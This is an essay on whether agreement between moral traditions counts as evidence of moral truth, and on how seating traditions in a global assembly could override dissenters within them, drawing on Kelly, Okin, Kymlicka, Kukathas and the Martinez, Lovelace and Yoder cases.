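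But equal weight follows only if the correlation between members' judgments is about the same in each tradition, and nobody seems to have measured it. A tradition is worth at most 20 independent judgments if the correlation is 0.05, and at most 2 if it is 0.5. A tradition that teaches by argument and tolerates dissenters probably has a lower correlation than one that punishes them, so it should count for more. Size may also matter indirectly, because a tradition with a billion adherents in eighty countries is likely to have many schools that disagree with one another. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a large group can still converge on the right answer, with a suitable voting rule, if the average covariance between its members becomes small as the group grows. Defenders of a large tradition could say that it meets this condition, but they would have to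 show that its members really disagree, as well as that it has many of them.

### Whether judges do better than chance

The case for giving traditions equal evidential weight rests on three assumptions:

- *Truth*: there is a right answer, or at least a better one, for people to find.
- *Competence*: people in each tradition do better than chance at finding it.
- *Separate errors*: people in different traditions don't tend to make the same mistakes.

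Condorcet's jury theorem supports trusting the majority only if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If judges are right less than half the time, adding more independent judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Most leading Christian, Muslim and Confucian scholars in 1500 would have said that slavery was not always wrong. Anyone who took their agreement as evidence would have become more confident of a terrible mistake.

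These scholars probably also shared a source of error. Few of them were slaves, and many belonged to classes that gained from slavery, so self-interest could easily explain their agreement whether or not they were right. Agreement is better evidence when a rule goes against the interests of the people who teach it. If landowners in several traditions teach that they must leave forests for people who will never pay them, self-interest explains their agreement much less well.

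### Copied answers

Philosophers have long argued that something is true because most people believe it. These *common consent* arguments are usually about the existence of God, but the theologian Richard Hooker also used one to defend moral principles, according to the encyclopedia entry *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God*. Thomas Kelly's *Consensus Gentium* (2011) carefully explains when such arguments work.

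Kelly imagines ten people who each do the same difficult calculation and get 138. This is good evidence that the answer is 138, because the best explanation of their agreement is that they got it right. But if one person did the calculation and the other nine copied, directly or through one another, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that one person's answer. How much widespread agreement supports a belief depends on whether we need the belief's truth to explain why so many people hold it.

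Kelly considers the argument that widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists. He thinks the best objection is that religious believers are more like people who copied an answer than people who reached it independently. He points out that nobody would think the intellectual case for Islam stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. He offers two partial replies. First, some peoples who had little contact with one another arrived at similar beliefs. Second, people who inherit a belief can later give it up, so their keeping it after years of experience and reflection is some evidence for it.

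The second reply works only where people are free to reject their tradition, as in Habermas's argument about cultures. So agreement between traditions is better evidence when each tradition could have lost its adherents but kept them.

Kelly argues that people make mistakes when they assess reasons, and that other people's conclusions help them notice. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, thought that a competent thinker should set other people's opinions aside and examine their reasons. On Kelly's view, even members of an assembly, who will hear the reasons anyway, can misjudge them. A member who finds the argument from whakapapa weak should therefore look at it again if she learns that a distant tradition reached the same conclusion by another route, though she may still reject it.

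### How many sources the Golden Rule has

The Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated, is the usual example of moral agreement across traditions. Versions of it appear in Confucian, Hindu, Buddhist, Greek, Jewish, Christian and Muslim texts. If these were seven independent traditions, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of members within each, they would count as about 70 independent judgements.

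Several of the traditions that teach the Golden Rule borrowed from one another. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus presents the rule as Jewish teaching, saying that it sums up the Law and the Prophets. Hillel, a Jewish teacher of about the same period, gave a negative version that forbids doing to others what is hateful to oneself. Isocrates had written something similar in Athens about three centuries earlier, and Greek culture had spread through Judea by Hillel's time. Muhammad's early followers lived among Jews and Christians, and Hinduism and Buddhism grew up side by side in India.

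Confucius is the clearest case of a separate source. The *Analects* credits him with a negative version of the rule, and he died about five centuries before Buddhism reached China. On this rough count the rule has three sources, in China, in India and around the eastern Mediterranean, or four if the Greeks and Jews arrived at it separately. Three sources would count as about 30 judgements, which is still three times as many as any single tradition could provide at the same correlation, however large it became.

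Conquest and missionary work have since carried the rule to many more people without adding new sources. A Peruvian Catholic and a Filipino Catholic may both believe it sincerely, but they probably learned it from a church that Spanish colonists brought. Missionaries also make the sources harder to count, because they often wrote the first accounts of the peoples they were trying to convert and may have described local sayings in Christian terms. Many Māori became Christians in the nineteenth century, so if a Māori philosopher and a Catholic now agree, an assembly should ask whether the Māori view is older than the missions. Whakapapa is older, but a conclusion someone draws from it today may not be.

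Teachers who had no contact with one another still had similar brains, which could explain why they agreed. Kelly imagines a world where everyone is born believing in God because the belief once helped people survive, whether or not it was true. Universal belief in that world would be poor evidence that God exists. The Golden Rule may have a similar explanation, since people who return favours do well in small groups. Kelly adds that a plausible explanation of this kind weakens the evidence even before anyone shows it is correct.

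People can rely on the same ability without sharing a bias. Two strangers who see that a tree is dying both rely on human eyesight, and nobody discounts their agreement for that reason. Eyesight is reliable because people who misjudged distances or missed predators were less likely to survive. It is much less clear that being wrong about morality made people less likely to survive, so evolution is a more serious worry for moral beliefs than for beliefs about trees.

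Even a small correlation between traditions weakens the evidence from their agreement. If it is 0.02, a fifth of the correlation within each tradition, the five traditions of 1,000 people each have an effective number of about 28 instead of 50. Adding more traditions raises this number, but never above 1/0.02, or 50.

The Golden Rule is also vague. The negative version forbids poisoning a neighbour's well, while the positive one may require people to share their own. Neither version makes clear whether "others" includes descendants, although someone who is glad that earlier people left forests standing could easily apply the rule to future generations. If the traditions share the wording but would apply it differently, they agree on less than it seems.

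### Seven rules in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), the anthropologists Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked for moral agreement more systematically, by testing whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They used an archive of ethnographies, detailed descriptions that researchers write after living with a community. Their sample covered 60 societies in six regions of the world. Its designers chose the societies to limit *Galton's problem*, which is that societies may share a custom because one borrowed it from another or both inherited it.

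The team found 3,460 relevant paragraphs in 603 sources and recorded whether each described any of the behaviours as good or bad. This gave 962 observations, and the behaviour was described as good in 961 of them. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

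The 99.9% figure exaggerates what the study can show. Coders were instructed to count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made positive results likely. The study had evidence for an average of only 4.4 of the seven rules per society, and missing evidence could mean that a rule was absent or that nobody wrote it down. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns that databases of this kind have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples. Half of the sources also date from 1967 or later, when many of the societies had long been in contact with missionaries and colonial officials.

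Reciprocity is the closest of the seven to the Golden Rule, but it includes seeking revenge as well as returning favours. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. Someone who treats worldwide approval of reciprocity as evidence for the Golden Rule should therefore explain why it isn't also evidence for revenge.

Shared evolution may be a further problem. Curry and colleagues think that humans value these behaviours partly because natural selection favoured cooperation. Choosing societies carefully can reduce the effects of borrowing, but if this theory is right, every society would still share this cause. The study is therefore good evidence that people approve of cooperating, but much weaker evidence that they are right to do so.

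Later work also shows how much room for disagreement the shared rules leave. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* describes a survey of 25,000 people that found common concerns behind everyday norms but different priorities among them. The University of Oxford's *Seven moral rules found all around the world* reports that the 60 societies also ranked their rules differently. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* reports that cooperation developed differently depending on local norms among more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and the Shuar communities of Ecuador. All five speakers at the assembly might approve of helping family and respecting other people's property, and still disagree about a father who cuts timber in a closed forest to repair his children's house.

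### If there are no moral truths

The argument that agreement between traditions is evidence of moral truth fits best with *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If realism is correct, independent traditions can converge on a moral truth roughly as people who work out the same sum separately can converge on the right answer.

The argument can work with a weaker assumption than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a jury theorem needs only some fact that makes an answer correct and does not depend on the vote. Constructivists, who think people in some sense make moral facts, can accept that such a fact exists if a society settled its standards before the vote. For example, a promise can be binding under rules that a community already accepts. This helps less with global deliberation, because humanity shares few settled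 standards, and people deliberate partly to settle more. If an answer is right only because the assembly reached it by a fair procedure, earlier agreement between traditions could not be evidence for it.

If there are instead no moral facts, and calling a forest closure right only expresses approval, then the assembly could not learn whether the closure is right by counting independent traditions. Counting them could still help with factual questions, such as whether forests recover after a closure, or what happens to a community that has lived by a rule for three centuries. Traditions could also help a member predict what she would approve of after long reflection, since they record what many other people came to approve of. What she would approve of is a fact about her, so independent traditions would still be better evidence of it than traditions that copied each other.

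Without moral truths, agreement would also keep its practical use, because people are more likely to follow a rule they already accept. This use depends on how many people accept the rule, regardless of whether they worked it out themselves or learned it from missionaries. A rule that a billion people accept is easier to put into practice than one that five small traditions discovered separately, so the case for ignoring a tradition's size would be much weaker.

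## Whether traditions would override their dissenters

When a speaker tells the assembly what a tradition holds about ancestors, the other members can judge the argument for themselves, but they have to trust the speaker that the tradition holds it. Many adherents may reject it, and the seat is most likely to go to people who already have power among them. The website Philosophie InDebate quotes the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, who thought that in most traditional cultures powerful men can "determine and articulate the group's beliefs, practices, and interests". Women, young people, heretics and recent converts usually have much less say. An assembly that tries to hear a neglected tradition could therefore help some of its adherents silence the rest. Kymlicka, in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998), advises caution when elites claim to speak for a group's traditions,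 because they may be protecting their position from members who interpret those traditions differently.

### Misreported, outvoted or bound

Suppose a speaker for a tradition tells the assembly that people owe it to their ancestors to keep land in the family, and that a daughter who marries an outsider should therefore give up her share. Nadia, who belongs to this tradition, accepts the duty but thinks it applies equally to sons and daughters.

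Giving Nadia's tradition a seat could harm her in three ways. The speaker could misreport her view by saying that everyone in the tradition accepts the rule about daughters. If the tradition has a single vote, the speaker could cast it for the rule, and Nadia would be counted as supporting a position she rejects. And if the assembly recommends that governments leave inheritance to each tradition, and her government agrees, the rule will bind her and she could lose her land.

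These harms can occur separately. Suppose the tradition has 500 women and 500 men, and 400 of the women and 50 of the men oppose the rule, which applies only to women. A speaker could ask all of them, report the result exactly, and still cast the vote for the rule, because its supporters win by 550 to 450. The vote would then override four in five of the women, even though the speaker had misreported no one.

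Counting traditions as blocs can also let a minority of people outvote the majority. Suppose five traditions each have 1,000 adherents and one vote. If 510 people in each of three traditions favour a proposal that everyone else opposes, it passes by three votes to two with the support of 1,530 people out of 5,000, or about 31%.

### Internal restrictions and external protections

Kymlicka's work on minority rights gives the standard way to decide which powers a group may have. An *internal restriction* limits the liberty of a group's own members, often to suppress dissent. An *external protection* shields a group from the decisions of the larger society, for example by reserving land for an Indigenous people or making newcomers wait several years before they can vote in local elections.

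As Kukathas explains in *Multiculturalism as fairness*, Kymlicka thinks liberals should accept external protections that make relations between groups fairer, but reject internal restrictions on members' right "to question and revise traditional authorities and practices". He bases both positions on members' freedom. People need a culture to give them meaningful options, and a majority can undermine a minority's culture by outvoting or outbidding it, so the minority has a claim to protection. But a group that forbids its members to question their inherited roles takes away the freedom that justified protecting it.

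Kymlicka considers a right to special representation for groups that suffer systematic disadvantage, which he sees as a temporary measure. A seat for Māori philosophy in a global assembly would be similar, although it would represent ideas rather than a people. It looks like an external protection, because it would change how outsiders treat the tradition without giving anyone new power over Māori people.

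One can also reject an internal restriction without forcing a group to give it up. Kymlicka argues in his later work that the larger society should not impose liberal rules on Indigenous peoples and others whose lands it conquered. Okin found his grounds for this exception unconvincing.

The distinction is hardest to apply when a single measure does both. In Quebec, the law reserves publicly funded English schooling mainly for children whose parents went to English schools in Canada. This protects French on a mostly English-speaking continent, but it also stops many French-speaking parents from choosing an English school. *Classifying Cultural Rights*, by the political theorist Jacob Levy, lists Quebec's restrictions on English among rules that limit outsiders' liberty to protect a culture. French speakers could fairly reply that some of these rules limit their liberty too.

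Watson (2009), in *Culture, Autonomy, and Nationhood*, argues that such cases are not rare, because some minority nations can survive as distinct cultures only if they restrict their own members, so external protections alone may not be enough. He nonetheless thinks liberals should accept Quebec's policies, because the alternative would ask too much of individual Quebecers. The legal scholar Janet Halley, more sceptical, questions Kymlicka's claim that groups can protect themselves from outsiders without threatening insiders. In *Culture Constrains*, she argues that the problems with cultural rights are much deeper than even Okin suggests.

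A rāhui also does both things. If a government enforces a forest closure, it keeps out loggers and walkers, but also a member of the community who wants to gather food there. So it is better to ask of every measure both what it protects the group from and what it does to a member who objects than to sort measures into two kinds. Both a rāhui and the inheritance rule bind members, but Nadia has a much stronger complaint. The inheritance rule is permanent and applies only to daughters, while a rāhui is temporary, applies to everyone, and leaves members free to argue against it.

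In a note to *Rights of Exit* (1998), the legal philosopher Leslie Green distinguishes a culture's survival from its *security*, which is protection only against unfair pressure to conform to the majority. Outsiders can give a culture security without controlling its members, but guaranteeing its survival may require controlling them, because they may want to change it.

### Women and other minorities within minorities

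Okin doubts that external protections are safe for women even when a group appears to respect their rights. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), she points out that the laws minorities most want to control are often those on marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, which tend to affect women's lives more than men's. People also pass on much of their culture at home, where outsiders rarely see how they treat one another.

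Okin cites a survey of legal claims by immigrant groups and Gypsies in Britain. A few concerned matters such as Sikhs' exemption from wearing motorcycle helmets. The great majority concerned practices such as child marriage, forced marriage and divorce rules biased against women, and almost all the court cases began with a complaint by a woman or girl. Many other women never complain, and officials may learn of their situation only by chance. In 1996 an immigrant from Iraq asked the police in an American town to find his missing daughter. He told them he had married off her and her sister, aged thirteen and fourteen, to two of his friends, who were in their late twenties. Okin thinks outsiders would probably never have heard of the marriages if he had not gone to the police.

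Kymlicka would deny special rights to groups that discriminate by sex. Okin replies that virtually no culture would pass this test if it covered discrimination at home. She also thinks he overlooks that the same cultural upbringing may give a boy confidence and a range of choices while teaching his sister that she is inferior. A girl's place within her culture therefore matters at least as much to her as whether the culture survives.

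Okin concludes that women, and especially young women, must have full representation in negotiations about group rights. Choosing a woman isn't enough, because older women often help enforce the group's rules. They may find it hard to question constraints that have shaped their whole lives, and their standing may depend on having raised obedient daughters and granddaughters. If Nadia's tradition sent her grandmother to the assembly, Nadia might be no better off.

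Okin chose her examples to show that a problem exists, and they do not show how often a tradition's speaker would misrepresent women. The problem is also not confined to minorities or religions. Okin mentions that Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, described how other peoples confined their wives and sold their daughters. Yet he defended keeping women from even watching debates in Parliament, arguing that they would distract the men. If the assembly gave seats only to traditions with a good record on women, liberalism, which Bentham greatly influenced, would probably not qualify either.

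Some feminists hesitated to make such criticisms. The political theorist Anne Phillips opens *Multiculturalism without Culture* by saying she felt that anxiety about cultural imperialism was making it hard for feminists to call any practice oppressive. Okin argued that activists in poorer countries did not share this hesitation. She quotes the programme that the 1995 world conference on women in Beijing adopted, which calls on governments to prohibit traditional practices that violate women's rights.

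Green applies a similar concern to everyone in a minority within a minority, whom he calls *internal minorities* (*Internal Minorities and their Rights*, 1994). They include heretics in a small church, gay members of a conservative community, and converts whose neighbours still follow the old religion. *Rights of Exit* observes that churches, ethnic groups, universities and families all restrict people in ways that would be obviously unjust if a state did the same, and that people who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". Self-government can create internal minorities too. Bisarya (2020), in *Protecting ethnic minorities within minorities*, notes that when a country draws regional boundaries to give one group a majority, others in the region may fear oppression by that new majority.

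In *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*, the legal theorist Ayelet Shachar describes how a fair-minded policy can make things worse for such people, which she calls the *paradox of multicultural vulnerability*. A state tries to treat a minority more fairly by letting it run more of its own affairs, but this allows the group's leaders to mistreat some of its members. In the worst cases, those members lose the benefit of their rights as citizens. The group as a whole gains, while a few members bear most of the burden. The assembly would produce this result if it tried to respect Nadia's tradition by letting it decide questions of inheritance.

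Shachar would still let states accommodate minorities, but she proposes dividing authority over a single area of life between the group and the state, so that neither controls all of it. For example, a religious court might decide whether a couple are still married under religious law, while a state court divides their property. A woman could then keep her religion without accepting its rules on what she may own. This seems a good answer to the inheritance rule, although it requires the two courts to agree on where one question ends and the other begins, and they may not.

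### Whether freedom to leave is enough

Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin about most of the facts. He accepts that elites usually dominate groups, that people may put up with a practice only because of their upbringing, and that many families bully their daughters into marriage. But he would still not interfere with groups as long as their members are free to leave.

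He gives two main reasons. First, a group's practices gain a certain minimal legitimacy when people stay in the group and don't reject them. He argues that treating a woman's acceptance as inauthentic also denies her a voice. Second, the usual remedy gives the state more power, and people who can capture power in a village are better placed than its weaker members to capture it in a capital. His example is Australia, where governments took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes. Most of these governments thought they were helping the children.

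This is a serious argument against letting officials reform families, but it gives little support to seats for traditions. Kukathas rejects group rights. He would not subsidise groups, protect them from decline or give their authorities explicit recognition, because official support entrenches whoever is in charge. A seat in a global assembly is a form of recognition. Anyone who defends such seats by saying that dissenters can always leave is using his argument about exit while ignoring his objection to official recognition.

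The main objection to relying on exit is that members can lose a great deal by leaving. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) lists what women who leave a minority community may lose, including their property, custody of their children, and contact with family and friends. Some countries also have no general society to join, because everyone belongs to one community or another. Green mentions a Canadian case in which two Hutterites sued for a share of their colony's assets after it expelled them. Hutterites hold their property in common, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused the claim to uphold the group's religious autonomy. Members who know they will leave with nothing have a strong reason to keep quiet.

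Kukathas could reply that people freely take large risks all the time. Green thinks this misses the point, since we don't let a state mistreat its citizens just because they could emigrate. Leaving a group would have to be much less risky than leaving a country before the freedom to leave could replace other rights. It often is, but a woman who has to choose between her children and her freedom may find emigrating easier than leaving the group. In the later *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), Kukathas discusses how a right of exit depends on the group, the society outside it, and the position of the person who wants to leave.

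When dissenters leave, the share of the group that agrees also rises. Of the 1,000 people in Nadia's tradition, 450 oppose the inheritance rule. If 200 of them leave, 250 of the remaining 800 oppose it, so dissent falls from 45% to 31% without anyone changing their mind. The speaker could then accurately report broader agreement.

Leaving protects dissenters least when a rule applies everywhere. A woman who dislikes her village's rules can move to a city, but moving would not help her if every government adopted a recommendation from a world assembly.

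### A mother, a wife and three teenagers

In three well-known disputes, courts or a committee had to decide between a group's rules and people inside the group.

The first began in Santa Clara Pueblo, a self-governing Native American community in New Mexico. In 1939 it adopted a rule that granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Two years later Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man. Their children grew up in the pueblo and stayed there as adults, but they could not vote in its elections. If their mother died, they would have no right to remain or to inherit her home. Martinez and one of her daughters sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which required tribal governments to give people equal protection of their laws.

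In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to one. It held that Congress had not authorised people to bring such claims against a tribe in federal court, except to challenge their detention, so it didn't decide whether the rule was fair. Martinez had a right to equal protection, but only members of the community whose rule she was challenging could enforce it.

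The membership rule shows how the same rule can protect a group and restrict some of its members. It kept outsiders from gaining a claim on scarce land, but at the expense of women. An appeals court had ruled for Martinez partly because the rule was recent and, in the court's view, failed to identify who was culturally a Santa Claran.

But there were reasons besides indifference to women to support the Supreme Court's position. Most tribes had opposed the 1968 Act. As Kymlicka explains, American Indians had good reasons to distrust federal courts, which had approved the seizure of their land and had no Indian judges at the highest level. Many Indian leaders accept the principles in the American Bill of Rights but don't want what Kymlicka calls "the court of their conquerors" to enforce them. He suggests relying on tribes' own courts and constitutions, and on international monitors who would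 check how a tribe treats its members and how the state treats the tribe.

Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman from the Tobique reserve in New Brunswick, took her complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee. She had lost her legal status as an Indian when she married a non-Indian man in 1970, though a Maliseet man who married a non-Indian woman would have kept his. After her marriage ended, she had no legal right to live on the reserve. The Canadian government told the committee that it wanted to change the law, but that Indians were divided about equal rights and it had to consult them first.

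In *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the committee found that Canada had violated Lovelace's right, as a member of a minority, to enjoy her culture with other members of her group. The Maliseet community she wanted to live in existed nowhere else, and the committee found that keeping her out was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve its identity. The Canadian parliament changed the law in 1985.

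Lovelace wanted to return to her community, so a right of exit would have been useless to her, and an individual right gave her a way back. The rule that excluded her was not clearly traditional either. Green's notes to *Rights of Exit* discuss a later Canadian case in which a court accepted anthropologists' evidence that membership in Indigenous communities had once been much more fluid. The exclusion of women who married out came from the Indian Act, which the Canadian parliament passed. If an assembly asked for the traditional rule on such marriages, a speaker might therefore describe one that colonial officials had introduced, sincerely believing it was old.

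*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned children aged fourteen and fifteen. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three fathers, two from the Old Order Amish and one from a related church, refused to send theirs after the eighth grade because they thought high school would draw the children away from their religion. A court fined the fathers, but the US Supreme Court sided with them, holding that the state's interest in one or two more years of schooling did not justify such a burden on their religious freedom.

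Justice William Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the case had become a contest between parents and the state although the children's future was at stake. "The children should be entitled to be heard," he wrote. One of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she did not want to attend high school for religious reasons of her own, so Douglas accepted the ruling as it applied to her father. Nobody had asked the other two, and he would have sent their fathers' cases back so that a court could hear the two children. The majority answered that the children were not parties to the case and that there was no evidence their parents were acting against their wishes.

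There was no evidence because nobody had looked for it. Still, hearing the children would not have settled everything. A fifteen-year-old who has to speak in front of her father and neighbours may not say what she thinks, and she may know too little about other lives to compare them with her own. Her schooling also affects whether she could leave later. Okin makes this point about boys in Israel's ultra-Orthodox schools, who learn almost no secular subjects and so are badly prepared for any life except religious study. Levy notes that Kymlicka rejects the *Yoder* ruling while Kukathas endorses it. This is awkward for Kukathas, because his theory relies on the freedom to leave, and the ruling lets parents make leaving harder.

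### What defenders of the seat can say

In these disputes, the council at Santa Clara, the Canadian parliament and the Amish fathers already had power over the people concerned. A tradition's speaker in an advisory assembly could tell the other members that daughters should lose their land, but would have no power to take it. The cases are therefore strong evidence about what happens when groups or governments control membership and schooling, but only indirect evidence about what would happen if traditions had a voice in a discussion.

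This is the best reply to the worry, but a speaker without any authority can still misreport Nadia's views. The speaker might also use the seat to ask for authority. If she persuades the assembly to recommend leaving inheritance to each tradition, and governments follow the recommendation, she will have helped give her tradition's leaders power over Nadia. The danger is greater when a tradition asks to control its adherents' marriages than when it asks everyone to leave forests standing, which gives nobody special power over those adherents.

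Defenders can add that dissent is part of a living tradition. If MacIntyre is right that traditions in good order contain continuing arguments, then a speaker who presents only the official answer has misdescribed her tradition, and Nadia is as much a part of it as the elders are. Kymlicka similarly thinks that members who demand human rights often do so to take part in interpreting their community's traditions. In *Varied Moral World*, his reply to Okin, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh gives an example of people using their tradition both to change it and to preserve it. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands freely chose to wear a headscarf at school, partly to reassure their conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wanted to be treated.

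Parekh's girls had room to do this because the headscarf's meaning was open to interpretation. Réaume, whom Green cites, argues that the standards of most such groups are vague enough to allow dissent. Moral teachings are often that vague, but Santa Clara's membership rule left the Martinez children no room to interpret it. Putting a tradition's teaching into an official statement for an assembly could also make it less vague, and so leave less room for dissent.

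Defenders can also point out that counting individuals silences small minorities. If a proportional lottery would seat a Māori member in only about one assembly in 84, it would seat a Māori woman in about one in 168. If one Māori woman in five rejected a particular teaching, one of these dissenters would be seated in about one assembly in 840. Although the lottery treats her the same as everyone else, she would almost certainly be absent, and so would any Māori member she might disagree with. Weighting the draw could improve her chances, but probably not by enough.

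An assembly of individuals protects dissenters in small traditions from having someone else speak in their name, though it does not guarantee them a hearing. That protection may matter more to them than being heard. For example, a woman who has quarrelled with her elders for years could reasonably prefer that nobody represent her tradition at all.

### Safeguards

Organisers could protect people like Nadia in several ways, and each way deals with different harms.

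| Safeguard | If the speaker misreports her | If the tradition votes as a bloc | If a rule would bind her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate seat for dissenters | Someone can correct the speaker immediately | Helps only if the seat has a vote | Helps before governments adopt the rule |
| Individual veto on basic rights | No help | No help | Strong protection, if someone will enforce it |
| Right of exit | No help | She stops counting towards the bloc | Depends on what leaving costs and where the rule applies |
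| Input limited to argument | No help | Removes the harm | Helps indirectly, because the tradition has to persuade others |

A separate seat for dissenters is closest to what Okin wanted. It would work best in discussion, where Nadia's representative could explain that many women accept the duty to ancestors but reject the rule about daughters. Giving that seat a vote is harder to justify. If the tradition and its dissenters had one vote each, their votes would cancel out when they disagreed, but when they agreed, people in that tradition would have two votes and those in other traditions only one. Dissenters also disagree among themselves, since some may want to reform the tradition and others to abandon it.

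The literary theorist Homi Bhabha objects in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow* that Okin's plan to represent younger women separately "smacks just a little of 'divide and rule'". Colonial governments often weakened peoples by choosing which of their members to listen to, and the organisers of a global assembly could do the same, even with good intentions. This danger is smaller if every tradition with a seat, including liberalism, has to make room for its dissenters, and if the dissenters choose their own representative.

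An individual veto would let a person refuse any rule that takes away one of her basic rights, whatever her tradition's representatives have agreed. The veto has to be limited to basic rights, or one person who wanted timber could end a rāhui for everyone. People will dispute which rights are basic, but freedom to choose a spouse, basic schooling and equal rights to property are good candidates. The veto also needs someone to enforce it. The *Martinez* case shows that an equal right may do little for a woman who can't take her claim outside the group, but the history of the federal courts explains why a group may refuse to let its old enemies judge it. Kymlicka's combination of local courts and international monitors is the most promising answer, although, as he says, the United States and Canada have refused to let any international body overrule them on Indigenous peoples' treaty rights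 and self-government.

A right of exit is worth having even though it is not enough. Governments can make it more useful by educating every child well enough to live elsewhere and by giving departing members a fair share of what they helped to build. Such a share would have helped the two Hutterites, but it could also ruin a small colony if several families left at once. People also need different amounts of help because, as Watson observes, leaving is harder for some than for others. A childless man with a trade may need little, while a mother of five may need a home, an income and a court that will let her keep her children.

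The simplest safeguard is to let traditions argue but not vote, which removes bloc votes. But a speaker who has no vote has even more reason to exaggerate how united her tradition is, because assembly members may take that unity as evidence. Organisers could therefore require each speaker to describe the main disagreements within her tradition, and let any adherent submit a correction before the assembly drafts its recommendations. Nadia could then write to the assembly to say that she accepts the duty to her ancestors but rejects the rule about daughters, without leaving her tradition or winning a seat.

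## Who speaks for a tradition, and how many there are

Nadia can correct her tradition's speaker only if the tradition has a speaker. Organisers first have to decide whether hers is a single tradition, several, or a branch of a larger one, and then who may speak for it. Sceptics about giving traditions any voice, seat or vote suspect that both decisions are bound to be arbitrary.

### One Christianity or fifty thousand

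Estimates of the number of Christian traditions vary widely. Pew Research Center's *Christians* (2012) puts about half of the world's Christians in the Catholic Church and 37% in a "broadly defined" Protestant tradition. Most of the rest are Orthodox, which makes three large traditions. Zurlo (2025), in *World Christianity*, reports 2,000 denominations in 1900 and 50,000 in 2025, many of which began as schisms. Zurlo also describes four major traditions, with two movements within them, using figures for 2024.

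The larger numbers depend heavily on what counts as one denomination. The World Christian Database's *glossary* (2025) defines a denomination as belonging to a single country, so the Catholic Church counts as 236 denominations. An article in the National Catholic Register, *We Need to Stop Saying That There Are 33,000 Protestant Denominations*, objects that an older count listed 8,142 self-governing congregations separately, though they might all believe the same doctrine. It adds that many Catholics like to cite the inflated total because they think it embarrasses Protestants.

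Such figures count organisations, and a church may split in two over who owns a building without any disagreement about what an assembly would discuss. Official lists of peoples are no better a guide to allocating seats. Cho and Ju (2017) note that the 2011 UK census recognised 18 ethnic categories and China's 2010 census recognised 56. If each category had a seat, the UK would get about a third as many seats as China, despite having less than a twentieth of its population.

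A more promising approach is to count positions on the question at hand. The political theorist Alan Patten says something similar about cultures in *Rethinking Culture* (2011), where what we should count as a culture depends partly on what we want to know. If the assembly asks what the living can do for the dead, it should hear at least two Christian speakers, because Catholics and Orthodox Christians pray for the dead and most Protestants don't. If it asks whether people should leave forests standing, Catholics, Orthodox Christians and Protestants might all say that the earth is God's and people only look after it, so one speaker could be enough.

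This makes the counting problem smaller, but someone still has to judge which differences matter, and the participants have a stake in the answer. If each tradition has one vote, a tradition can gain votes by splitting, so its rivals have a reason to insist that it is still one. Without votes, a mistake does much less harm, since counting one tradition as two usually leads to a repetitive speech at worst. Speeches still take time, though, and fifty of twenty minutes each would fill nearly 17 of the 2026 assembly's 42 hours.

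### Cultures without clear edges

Traditions are hard to count, and some philosophers also question whether they are distinct units. Seyla Benhabib argues in *The Claims of Culture* that cultures are divided by conflicts over their own boundaries, and that many theorists and activists wrongly treat them as clearly defined wholes.

In *The Lies That Bind*, Appiah makes a similar criticism of the popular account of "Western culture" as something precious that passed from the Greeks to the Romans and then to Europe. This account leaves out the scholars in ninth-century Baghdad who translated Plato and Aristotle into Arabic, and Ibn Rushd, a Muslim philosopher born in Córdoba in the twelfth century, whose commentaries were crucial to Europe's rediscovery of Aristotle. If an assembly had one seat for Western thought and another for Islamic thought, both speakers could reasonably claim Aristotle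 and part of his influence on Aquinas.

Appiah also denies that a shared essence holds an identity together over time. What made England distinctive in Chaucer's time isn't what makes it distinctive now. Each generation inherits the label and attaches different things to it.

Patten, who wants to defend minority cultures, presents the criticism as a dilemma. If certain beliefs define a culture, then people who reject those beliefs don't belong to it, and protecting the culture may mean pressuring them. If no beliefs define it, it is unclear how anyone could tell one culture from two, or a culture that has changed from one that has disappeared.

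But a group can exist without clear boundaries. Appiah's own example is the Ewe, a people who live mostly in Ghana and Togo. Their language shades into neighbouring ones, and people can argue about whether someone with one Ewe parent is Ewe. Still, large numbers of people say they are Ewe, and many of their neighbours agree. Appiah would, however, give up the idea of "Western civilisation" altogether. *Why is Kwame Anthony Appiah's proposal to dismiss the concept of "The West" premature?* replies that any discussion of colonialism would be empty without the term. But a term that is useful for describing history may not be a good name for a seat in a global deliberation.

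Patten answers the dilemma by saying that people share a culture when they were formed by the same institutions and practices, whose history is partly separate from that of the institutions and practices that formed outsiders. He compares this to the way many biologists define a species by its line of descent rather than by a list of traits. Quebec changed dramatically in the 1950s and 1960s, but its culture continued because French-speaking Quebecers were still bringing up the next generation. A culture can also branch. By 1800 the French and the French Canadians had different cultures, and both continued the French culture of 1600.

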